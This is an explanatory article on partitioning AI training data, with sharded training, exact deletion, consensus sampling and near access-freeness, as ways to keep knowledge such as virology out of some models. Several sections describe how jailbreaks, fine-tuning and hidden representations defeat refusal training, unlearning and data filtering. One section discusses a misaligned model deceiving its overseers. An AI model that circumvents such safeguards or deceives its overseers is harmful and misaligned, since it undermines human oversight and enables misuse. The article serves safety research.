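# Partitioning training data so that dangerous knowledge is missing from some AI models

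## What it means to keep dangerous knowledge out of some models

In AI safety, partitioning training data means dividing the text used to train models so that some models, or some parts of one model, never learn from material on a dangerous subject. Dangerous knowledge here means knowledge that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm, such as certain expertise in virology or cyberattacks. Much of it also has legitimate uses, such as developing vaccines, so a developer may want to keep it in one model and out of another instead of excluding it from both. The idea borrows from older research on sharded training, which lets a company delete one person's data without retraining everything, and on near access-freeness, a standard for generating text without copying a copyrighted work.

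### How a fact gets into a model, and why it stays

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training begins with random weights. A program feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Whatever the model can later state about a virus results from many such adjustments and is not stored in one particular place, but spread across weights that also do other work.

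How well a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in training. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews work in which researchers planted invented facts in a training run and saw many small "micro-updates" that decayed unless the fact came up again. A learning curve in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), for models with 360 million weights, shows accuracy on invented facts rising quickly over roughly the first 300 exposures and flattening near 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a similar pattern for real facts in successive snapshots of the OLMo model, where a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it.

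This is mostly good news for a developer who wants a model not to know something, because a filter that misses a few documents may still leave the model unable to state what they contain. The exact numbers are not a reliable guide, since a model with 360 million weights is tiny by current standards and a bigger one may need fewer repetitions. A model may also learn a fact without reading a document that states it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that text about other facts can contain enough for a model to work out an answer, or at least to guess well.

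Pretraining, the first stage of training, gives a model its capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Later training mainly brings them out in a form people can use. Refusal training, a part of this later training, rewards the model for declining certain requests. An output classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that blocks harmful-looking answers. Neither erases the underlying facts from the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges this about its own safeguards in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, and adds that a determined attacker may still get past them with a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat a model's defences.

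Unlearning retrains a finished model to remove chosen knowledge, but the model's internal state can still contain an answer that no longer appears in its output. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain why this can happen. The last step of a model multiplies its internal state R by a matrix W to get a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. So if there is a direction v for which Wv has the same value in every entry, moving R along v doesn't change the probabilities either, and the internal state can hold information along v without affecting the output. Under some assumptions about noise, they prove that the output can carry zero information about a sensitive answer while the internal state carries an arbitrarily large amount.

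The proof shows only that a model can retain hidden knowledge after unlearning, but the researchers also observed this in experiments. After each of three unlearning methods, a model gave the wrong year for a celebrity's stag party, while a small decoder they had trained on an earlier layer still recovered the correct year, 2005.

### Partitions and structural guarantees

A partition divides the training data and determines which models, or which parts of a model, may learn from which data. Each piece is called a shard, and a model trained on one shard or a selection of shards is called a constituent model. A clean model is trained without the data on a particular dangerous subject, while a full model is trained on all the data. Because the term applies to one subject at a time, a model can be clean for virology but not for cyberattacks.

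Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is attractive because it could provide a structural guarantee, a safety claim based on how a developer built a system rather than how the system behaved in tests. Tests cover only a few thousand of the endless possible prompts, but the claim that no virology document ever changed a model's weights doesn't depend on which prompts were tested. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, if training never included data from some source, those data cannot have affected the model's parameters. The guarantee must also cover the ancestry of any synthetic training text, because text written by a model trained on the excluded data can pass on what that model learned.

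### Three ways to arrange the models

The simplest arrangement gives the public a model without the dangerous knowledge and offers a full model only to vetted users. An early description is Greenblatt's (2024) *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from Redwood Research. In this proposal, the developer removes biology data, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from the training set and checks that the resulting model is weak in biology. For users who need the subject, the developer trains a copy further on the excluded data and offers it through a separate service with identity checks, higher prices, automated monitoring and human audits of suspicious queries.

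Greenblatt calculates that the vetted service could tolerate mediocre monitoring if attackers need many queries. If a would-be attacker needs 100 queries and the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. This result depends heavily on the number of queries and on the detections being independent. With ten queries, the chance drops to about 40%, and Greenblatt acknowledges that a threat involving only a few, very good answers might be a crux.

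The argument for vetting people starts from the "dual-use dilemma" described in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025). The same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, and an attacker can break a harmful question into mundane ones. A safeguard that judges content alone will therefore refuse some honest researchers and serve some attackers, however strict it is. Verified credentials add information that a user cannot make up in the prompt. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (NTI, 2026) applies the idea to biology, with tiers based on the risk of the tool and the kind of access a user receives. A cheaper variant needs no full model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving a clean model a database of dual-use material and connecting the database only for trusted users.

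A developer can instead train several models, each lacking a different combination of dangerous subjects. A vetted virologist doesn't need attack code, so a model trained on virology but not cyberattacks fits the security principle of least privilege, under which people get only the access their work requires. With n dangerous subjects there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the four subjects in Anthropic's experiments give 16. Anthropic considers even two separately filtered frontier models too expensive to train. This is the motive for removable modules, which are sets of weights that each hold one subject and that a developer can delete.

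This second arrangement achieves little unless the developer also splits access to the models. If one model lacks knowledge of virology and another lacks knowledge of cyberattacks, a person with access to both can take each question to the model that can answer it.

Making the models answer jointly closes that hole. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a procedure for k models, of which some number s are safe:

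1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are two models and s = 1. The full model gives a dangerous answer a probability of 1 in 10, and the clean model gives it 1 in 10,000. The lower probability is 0.0001 and the average is about 0.05, so the answer passes about 0.2% of the time. An everyday answer to which both models give 1 in 10 always passes. For any set of outputs considered harmful, the chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models.

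The procedure may return no answer if the models overlap too little, meaning that they place little probability on the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues concede that even benign language models may have very little overlap. They also had hidden misbehaviour in mind, such as planted flaws in code, and assume that some of the models are safe without knowing which. Partitioning the training data would determine in advance which models were not trained on a given subject. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method with a step that identifies models that are unsafe for a given task and excludes them from the group decision.

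### Four claims that sound alike

The claim "this model doesn't know virology" can mean that the model wasn't trained on virology data, that it lacks the knowledge, that it lacks the capability, or that nobody could give it the capability. People easily shift between these meanings, and this causes a good deal of the disagreement about data filtering (finding and removing chosen material before training).

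Of these claims, a partition directly ensures only that the data is absent from the training set, and even then somebody has to find the data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of the image generator CommonCanvas. Its training set held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model could still produce the character because Mickey appeared in people's personal photographs.

Knowledge is absent from a model only if the model's weights don't encode it, and even a perfect filter on the training data doesn't guarantee that. A model may infer the missing knowledge from innocuous material. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry curriculum already contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and nobody proposes removing high-school chemistry from training data. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model infers a fact from hints scattered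 across documents that never state it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from filtered data.

What a model can do depends partly on what the user types and which tools the model can use. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked knowledge of the relevant biology, could still answer questions about it well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

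Partitioning cannot prevent a model from acquiring the capability later. A full model is a model that has also trained on the excluded data, so anyone with a clean model's weights, that data and enough computing power can continue the training. A sensible claim about partitioning is therefore about how much data, computing power and skill someone would need to add the capability.

| Claim | What it describes | Evidence that can test it |
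|---|---|---|
| The data was absent | The training set | Training records and audits of the filter; proofs about deletion, which show when a shard's influence is truly gone |
| The knowledge is absent | The weights | Experiments that train matched models with and without the data; experiments on inference from scattered hints |
| The capability is absent | The model with its prompt, tools and companion models | Tests that supply the missing text; attempts to combine several models; proofs that bound what a group of models will output |
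| The capability cannot be acquired | What somebody could do next | Retraining attacks, with their cost in data and money; attempts by outsiders on released models |

Calculations of what a partition costs test none of these claims. They bear on whether a developer would ever build one.

### Whom a partition could stop

The weakest attacker is a user who can only prompt the model, whose weights stay on the developer's machines. The missing knowledge provides most of the protection against this user, since even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help if it is deeply ignorant, as O'Brien argues in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. The user may still paste in a paper that the model never saw. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can search for such material could use it without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because the model could still help a novice by explaining a hard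 paper.

Models with open weights are a much harder case, because anyone may download them and train them further. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that any limit on a model's knowledge has to survive release and fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts). Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Filtering lasts longer, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that restoring what their filter had removed cost about $80 in computing time, even in their largest model.

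Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads open weights can, and may also be able to choose which model to steal. If the developer keeps both a full model and one without the dangerous knowledge, partitioning protects against theft only to the extent that the full model is better secured, perhaps by keeping it on fewer machines and giving fewer people access. Removable modules have the same problem, since a copy stolen with its modules in place is a full model.

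The last adversary is the model itself, if training has given it goals that its developers did not intend. Guarding against it requires excluding different text. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) argues that to deceive its overseers, a model would need to know that it is in training, roughly how training works, what the overseers reward and how they look for deception. Much of this information is on a few websites and in machine-learning papers, and by the post's rough estimate, removing those would eliminate about 80% of the relevant material.

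A model that has read no safety research makes a poor assistant for safety research, so the post suggests testing the model first and then teaching it the subject under close watch. The post also accepts that a superintelligent system might infer the missing knowledge, but still favours exclusion because the downside is small. Excluding knowledge limits what a model can do but does not remove any bad goals it has. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

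### The 2023 case for exclusion

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (June 2023), Soice, Rocha and colleagues reported a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics for an hour. Refusals rarely hindered the students. Soice and colleagues presented the exercise as qualitative, with virtually no controls, but the remedy they proposed does not depend on its details: "an LLM cannot disclose or conceptually reason using information it lacks". Their preliminary assessment was that removing under 1% of the publications in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. They admitted that models would then contribute less to virology and neighbouring fields, but called such contributions distant and theoretical. That judgement now looks dated, since by 2026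 Maiwald and colleagues were describing specialised biological models as driving rapid advances in biotechnology.

The same year, ShayBenMoshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, made a more general proposal in the post *On excluding dangerous information from training*. ShayBenMoshe argues that a small classifier can easily detect text on a narrow subject such as offensive cybersecurity, and that it can afford to miss some because models need many examples to learn anything. Most legitimate users never need the subject, so in this view developers lose little by leaving it out, and those who do need it can train narrow models. Anyone seeking to misuse the knowledge would then have to train an advanced model, or obtain one's weights and fine-tune them, which takes know-how, money and time. A misaligned model would have to look the knowledge up or reinvent it. ShayBenMoshe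 expects other dangers from misalignment to arrive before models can do that, so exclusion leaves more time for safety work. ShayBenMoshe explicitly does not claim that it would solve alignment, eliminate all risk from near-term models or greatly reduce the risk from superintelligence.

A commenter objected that a model ignorant of security will write insecure code that people then put on the internet. ShayBenMoshe answered that writing safe code requires knowing common bugs and how to avoid them, but that ordinary programmers don't need to know how to exploit them. These two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate than the reply implies. Greenblatt was happy to remove biology from the main model, but thought that making it incapable of cybercrime was probably not achievable, and planned to rely on monitoring there. On this view, biology is a more promising candidate for partitioning because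 fewer everyday tasks require the dangerous knowledge.

The argument from know-how, money and time has since weakened. The $80 recovery shows how little the computing can cost. Know-how is also getting easier to obtain. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes an experiment as a proof of concept that coding agents are making the safeguards on biological AI models more fragile. Data may be the barrier that lasts longest. It cost over $200,000 to produce a set of relatively harmless stand-in documents and test questions for research on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely hazardous material to be substantially harder to put together.

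## Proofs about deletion: training on separate shards

To show that a document never influenced a model, a developer needs a training procedure that confines each document's influence to a known part of the system. In ordinary training, each adjustment to the weights builds on earlier ones, so a document used on the first day affects every later adjustment, and no efficient method exists for subtracting its influence afterward. Retraining from scratch without the document works, but it is expensive. Privacy law made this a practical problem, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand that companies erase their data, and a company can't retrain a large model every time somebody uses that right. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training, which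 makes it possible to retrain only a small part of the system.

### The procedure

1. The developer divides the training examples at random into S disjoint shards, so that each example sits in exactly one of them.
2. A separate constituent model trains on each shard. The models exchange nothing while they train.
3. Within each shard, the developer divides the examples further into R slices. Training begins with the first slice, continues on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on. Before adding a slice, the program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights.
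4. To answer a query, every constituent model makes a prediction, and the most common answer wins.

When someone asks to have an example deleted, the developer looks up its shard and slice, loads the last checkpoint saved before training on that slice, and retrains that shard's model from there on the remaining data. The other S − 1 models stay as they are.

A single deletion therefore takes about 1/S of the computation of a full retraining. Slicing helps less, because deleting an example from an early slice means repeating nearly all of that shard's training. Averaged over all positions, adding slices brings the saving closer to a factor of 1.5 but never past it. Slicing also requires storing all the checkpoints.

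### Why the deletion is exact

Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning by comparing two cases. In one, a developer trains a model on a dataset that includes an example d, then uses a procedure to delete d. In the other, d was never in the dataset. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so each case produces a probability distribution over possible models. The procedure achieves unlearning if the two distributions are identical. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) call this exact removal in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, and define it over the model's outputs instead of its weights.

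The proof is short because each model trains on only one shard. Suppose d is in shard 7. The other models never read shard 7, so their distributions are the same whether d was deleted or never included. Model 7 restarts from a checkpoint saved before it first trained on d and continues on data without d, so its distribution also matches. The vote follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the training data, so the whole system has the distribution it would have had without d. This argument makes no assumption about the size or design of the models, and it shows that no influence of d remains. Differential privacy, an older technique, limits how far any one example can change a model, but as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, the limit has to stay above zero or the model would learn nothing.

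Nobody can confirm the deletion by inspecting the weights, because two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, and runs on different data can produce the same ones. The evidence is in the training procedure, and Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that regulators could audit the code. A partition of dangerous knowledge would need this kind of structural guarantee, though the guarantee assumes an honest developer.

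The proof's conditions are easy to break. One is that people choose what to delete without regard to how the model turned out. Mercuri and colleagues cite work by Gupta and others showing that deletion requests that depend on the model require a modified version of SISA. A developer makes such a request by deleting documents after tests show that the model has dangerous knowledge.

Isolation between shards is also easy to lose. In *IDSISA*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of SISA's lost accuracy by letting a model that is being retrained learn from the predictions of the unaffected models. If model 3 learns from model 5 this way, and somebody later deletes an example from shard 5, model 3 still carries a trace of that example. They prove that the developer can restore the guarantee by retraining every model that the trace could have reached. They also call Bourtoule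 and colleagues' requirement distributional exactness and distinguish it from causal exactness, which holds if the computation that produced the weights never used the deleted example or anything derived from it.

For dangerous knowledge, causal exactness seems to be the property that matters, because it also rules out influence through another model's outputs. It matters little whether the weights follow exactly the distribution they would have had if virology papers didn't exist.

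### Speed and accuracy in the original tests

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each test used 20 shards of 50 slices each, and the developer handled all the deletion requests in one batch. The table's second column follows from the dataset sizes, and the fourth from the formula 1 − (1 − 1/20)^K for K requests at random positions.

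| Dataset | Examples per class in each shard | Deletion requests | Expected share of shards to retrain | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | about 6,250 | 8 | 34% | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN | about 3,000 | 18 | 60% | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | about 64 | 39 | 86% | 1.36× | 19.45 points (top-5) |

The speed-up probably fell mostly because the number of deletion requests rose, rather than because SISA works badly on harder tasks. The researchers set the requests at about 0.003% of each dataset, so the larger datasets had more of them and more shards needed retraining. With only four requests on a smaller version of ImageNet, the speed-up was 8.01×.

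The loss of accuracy depends on the task. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, so losing 19.45 points on this lenient measure is severe. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute such losses to the small number of examples per class that each constituent model is trained on. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting their votes recovered about four points of top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

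Transfer learning, in which training starts from a model that has already learned a related task, helped much more. Bourtoule and colleagues summarize the remaining loss as about 2 points, but the experiment behind this figure tested models on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, rather than on ImageNet. They took a model trained on all of ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-100, divided into ten shards. The loss was about 4 points when only the first guess counted and under 1 point for top-5.

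This remedy weakens the guarantee because all the constituent models now start from the same base, and SISA has no way to delete anything the base learned. For a language model, the base would be the pretrained model, where most of the dangerous knowledge would come from.

### Twenty shards and one subject

A person who invokes the right to erasure usually asks for the deletion of a few records, but a subject such as virology covers a great many documents, which random placement scatters across the shards. With 20 shards, the probability that a given shard doesn't contain a particular randomly placed document is 0.95, and the probability that it contains none of n such documents is 0.95ⁿ. The expected number of shards with none of the n documents is therefore 20 × 0.95ⁿ.

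| Documents on the subject | Shards left untouched, random placement | Shards left untouched, all placed in one shard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | about 12 | 19 |
| 60 | about 0.9 | 19 |
| 1,000 | none (about 10⁻²¹) | 19 |

With 60 documents, about one in three random divisions leaves no shard untouched. Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA also stops saving time at about 60 deletion requests, because its advantage over full retraining disappears at about three requests per shard. They considered this limit acceptable because real deletion requests affect only about one record in a million. A whole subject makes up far more of the data. Soice and colleagues' proposal for biology involved removing up to 1% of the publications in PubMed, a share that could be some 300 times the 0.003% of the dataset removed in these tests.

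Placing the documents deliberately solves the problem, and Bourtoule and colleagues had already tried a version of this for privacy. If a company knows which users are most likely to demand deletion, it can put their data together in a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries whose citizens requested deletion at different rates, this reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy by about one point (94.4% against 95.7%). S K and colleagues instead grouped examples that are similar and that strongly affect the model's predictions. With random placement, a typical request affected eight or nine of their ten shards. Grouping reduced this to between two and five, a range that covers two inconsistent figures in their paper. That would be a good result for a privacy office, but if a subject is spread over even two shards, the models trained on both are unclean.

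To put a whole subject in one shard, the developer has to know which documents belong to it. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) uses CIFAR-10, where every picture already has one of ten labels. It assigns each class to a single shard and records the assignments in a table. To delete "dog", the developer looks up its shard, removes the dog pictures and retrains that shard's model. This took about 17 to 19 seconds with two shards of three slices each, compared with 70 for full retraining, and afterwards the system never answered "dog".

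Even with so few shards, accuracy fell from 81.67% for a single model trained on all the data to about 67% with two shards and about 56% with three. Mahi and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by adding a gating network, a small model that selects which constituent model should classify each picture. This raised accuracy with two shards to 73%.

They describe the deletion as exact but leave the gating network unchanged, arguing that it learns only which shard a picture belongs to. But the network learned this from pictures that included the dogs, so the dog pictures still influence its weights. Bourtoule and colleagues had considered a similar controller and rejected it, partly because they would have to retrain it whenever somebody deleted its training data. The same concern applies to any component that several shards share.

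Biology documents don't come labeled by subject, and their subjects overlap. A paper on vaccine design, for example, could reasonably go with medicine or with virology. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in a survey also titled *Machine Unlearning*, warn that SISA may work poorly for data that does not divide easily into independent shards. A classifier or people must therefore decide which documents count as dangerous knowledge, and the proof does not cover those decisions.

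### Sharding and language models

Researchers have mostly judged SISA impractical for pretraining a language model. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) attributes this to the need to store the models and their checkpoints, retrain them, and run every constituent model for each answer. According to *SoK* (2026), more shards reduce the computation needed for each deletion but leave the developer with more models to train and maintain. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also judges SISA impractical, and adds that it needs specialised training pipelines. Most work on language models therefore applies the idea to further training of an already pretrained model, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports.

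Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use layers in place of checkpoints. They freeze the pretrained weights and add small trainable components called LoRA adapters to the model's layers. The adapter in the last layer trains on slice 1, the adapter in the layer before it on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If someone deletes a document in slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones, and the model keeps running without retraining. Deleting a document in slice 1 would disable every adapter, so the developer trains several copies with the slices in different orders and switches to whichever copy has lost the fewest adapters.

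In tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 13 billion weights, models trained this way scored within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In a separate test on images, with five shards of four slices each, plain SISA without retraining had no working model left after about 40 deletions, while the new method could handle more.

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, give each person or author a separate shard, using up to 2,500 shards. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on each shard and add the resulting weight changes together to make one merged model. Subtracting a shard's change deletes that shard exactly, as long as the developer can reproduce the change precisely. Simple merging worked badly at this scale. With 200 invented authors, the merged model did no better than the base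 model on questions about them. Storing a mask for each shard that selects the weights relevant to it raised the probability of a correct answer to 99%. With 500 shards, deleting them all one by one took about 250 times less computing than retraining on the remaining data each time. They state that the method cannot delete anything from the pretrained base model.

Exact deletion is possible without shards, but deleting scattered data can still mean repeating most of the training. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that records every step of a training run so that a program can replay it with the deleted examples blanked out. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a reference run in every weight. But the replay has to start before the first deleted example, and for m examples at random positions, the expected share of the run to repeat is about m/(m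 + 1). That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. In the test with 2.8 billion weights, which deleted a random 5% of the examples, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to placement by subject in a large language model. It starts with a model trained on public text and adds separate sub-networks, called experts, for seven kinds of data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert trains only on its own data while the public part stays frozen. A router selects which experts process each token. Each expert's part of the router also trains only on that expert's data, which avoids the flaw in Mahi and colleagues' gating network. Removing an expert and its part of the router removes the influence of its dataset.

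Shi and colleagues built models of up to 37 billion weights this way, and the experts improved on the public model by an average of 41% in relative terms across 31 tasks. So isolation doesn't have to reduce accuracy as much as it did on ImageNet, at least when all the experts share a good base. But to keep news and creative writing out of that base, the researchers had to run a classifier over the public web text. Any news article the classifier missed was used to train the shared model, and removing the news expert won't undo that.

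### What an exact deletion certifies

An exact deletion proves that particular documents contributed nothing to the remaining weights, but it does not prove that the model is ignorant of the subject. A developer asked to remove a fact or a capability from a language model may also have no list of documents to delete. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that facts and capabilities may come from unknown records.

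Suppose a training set contains 1,000 documents on a dangerous subject. A classifier finds 950 of them, and the developer places those in shard 20. The 50 that it missed fall at random among the other 19 shards, and the expected number of shards that receive none is 19 × (18/19)⁵⁰, or about 1.3. Deleting shard 20 would be exact for the 950 documents, yet nearly all the remaining models would have been trained on at least one of the missed documents. Each would have been trained on only two or three of them on average, probably too few to learn much, but the proof doesn't show this, so it would need testing.

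In one of Abdullah X's experiments, exact deletion barely changed a model's behaviour. After 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors were deleted, the distribution of the model's scores on those 400 questions differed from the original by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Abdullah X draws no conclusion about the cause, because the experiment lacked the necessary controls and the model may have learned little about those authors in the first place. A certificate of exact deletion would have been correct here, but a reader could not have learned from it how the model answers.

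Placing a subject in its own shard also leaves the combined system as capable in that subject as before, until the developer drops the shard. Suppose 20 models choose among 100 possible answers by averaging their probabilities. Nineteen were not trained on the subject and give every answer 1%, while the twentieth gives the correct one 99%. The average for the correct answer is 5.9%, and every other answer gets less than 1%, so the system answers correctly. A router would get the same result more directly by sending the question to the twentieth model. Developers aggregate models to recover the accuracy that sharding loses, and doing so recovers dangerous knowledge just as well.

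Dropping the shard is at least quick. If it contains only the dangerous subject, the developer has nothing to retrain and can run the other 19 models on their own. With SISA, the developer can prove which model each document influenced, but this doesn't limit what the full set of models will produce while all of them are in use.

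## Proofs about copying: staying close to a model that never saw the work

Copyright law gives developers a reason to limit what their models produce, as well as to track which data each model learned from. In the United States, someone suing over copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. A developer can hardly deny access when the work is in the training set, so the defence has to rest on similarity. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) proposed near access-freeness (NAF) for this purpose in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Under NAF, a model may learn from a copyrighted work, but its chance of producing something similar has to stay close to that of a model that never saw the work.

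### The definition

The definition needs a comparison model for every copyrighted work C. A function called safe maps each C to safe_C, a model trained without access to C. The obvious way to get safe_C is to remove C from the training data and retrain, but this requires a separate model for each work. Vyas and colleagues also suggest using a model trained only on data older than C.

A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every output y,

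p(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y|x).

In other words, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities never exceeds k, so k is measured in bits. The largest value of this logarithm over all outputs is called the maximum KL divergence. The ordinary KL divergence is the average over the model's outputs, and limiting the average still allows a few outputs to have values far above the limit.

Because the inequality holds for each output, it also holds for any set of outputs. Let E be the set of all texts substantially similar to C. Adding up the inequality over E gives the event bound:

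p(E|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(E|x).

Suppose the safe model has a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ of producing a near-copy of some paragraph by accident. With k = 20, the model p is at most 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to do so, so its probability is still at most 2⁻²⁸⁰.

The bound helps only if the safe model is unlikely to produce the work. If a user pastes a paragraph of the work into the prompt and asks for it to be repeated, the safe model will repeat it, and p may too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. They leave the acceptable size of k open because the amount of information that makes something copyrightable differs between, for example, a poem and a picture.

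NAF restricts a model's outputs, not the contents of its weights. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a protected model may contain a full description of its training data, and that they do not try to stop anyone from reconstructing the data from the weights.

### Taking the lower of two probabilities

Two models are enough if each copyrighted work appears in only one document. The developer splits the data into two shards and trains a constituent model on each, q₁ and q₂. Whichever shard holds C, the other model never saw it and can serve as safe_C. The developer now needs a model that stays close to both q₁ and q₂. The method CP-Δ (short for "copy protection") gives each output the lower of its two probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

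p(y|x) = min(q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of the lower probabilities over all outputs. The bound on k takes two steps:

1. The lower probability is never more than q₁ or q₂, so p is never more than 1/Z times either of them. Therefore k ≤ log(1/Z).
2. For each output, the difference |q₁ − q₂| equals q₁ + q₂ minus twice the lower probability. Summed over all outputs, this is 2 − 2Z. Half of that sum is the total variation distance (TV), which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. So Z = 1 − TV.

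Together they give k ≤ −log(1 − TV(q₁, q₂)). Here k depends only on Z, the overlap between the two models. It is at most 1 bit if the models share half of their probability mass, and at most about 10 bits if they share a thousandth. If they don't overlap, no model can be near access-free for any finite k.

Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with two models that behave identically, except that each has memorised a different text and reproduces it half the time.

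| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Text B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each model copies half the time, and the combination never copies. The total variation distance is 1/2, so the bound on k is 1 bit. The bound is exact, because every harmless output becomes twice as likely. Vyas and colleagues call the bound loose by a factor of two here, but that applies only to their second version of CP-Δ, which multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales. That version controls the ordinary KL divergence. Its bound in this example is 2 bits, and the true value is 1.

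Combining the two models reduces quality little if they are similar, because p is no further from either model than they are from each other. If they differ by 1%, and all of that 1% comes from each model reproducing its own memorised works, p stays within 1% of both without reproducing those works. But this compares p with models trained on half the data, and doesn't show how much better a single model trained on all of it would have been.

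### Rejection sampling and works that appear more than once

For long texts, nobody can add up the lower probabilities over every possible output. The alternative, CP-k, needs only samples and their probabilities, and it can start from a full model p trained on all the data:

1. Draw an output y from p.
2. Compute its probability under p and under each of the safe models.
3. Accept y if p's figure is at most 2ᵏ times that of every safe model. Otherwise draw again.

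If a share ν of the draws passes, the final model is near access-free with a bound of k + log(1/ν), and an answer takes 1/ν draws on average. Setting k so that half the draws pass adds one bit to the bound and requires about two draws per answer. But ν depends on the prompt. If only one draw in a million passes, the bound grows by 20 bits and an answer takes a million draws on average. A smoother variant gradually lowers the probability of accepting a draw as the ratio rises, much as consensus sampling does.

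Famous works usually appear in more than one document. If a work appears in m documents, Vyas and colleagues divide the data into m + 1 shards and train a model on each. The m documents can occupy at most m shards, so at least one model is trained without the work, and the combination takes the lowest probability among all m + 1 models. The developer needs to know only the maximum number of copies, not where they are, but the number of models grows with that maximum. A poem quoted on 99 pages requires 100 models, each trained on about 1% of the data. A developer who can find the copies can put them all in one shard and needs only two shards. For this reason, Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping data by content or author, though they expect any such grouping to be approximate.

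### Tests on pictures and text

To test CP-k, Vyas and colleagues trained image generators on CIFAR-10 plus many copies of two other pictures, which stood in for copyrighted works. The copies made up about 2% of the training set, and each picture went into a different shard. The model trained on everything reproduced both pictures, and the model trained on each shard reproduced the picture in that shard. With a threshold of k = 500, CP-k rejected 3.5% of the full model's outputs. The researchers inspected 2,000 accepted outputs, by eye and by measuring their distance from the two originals, and found no copies.

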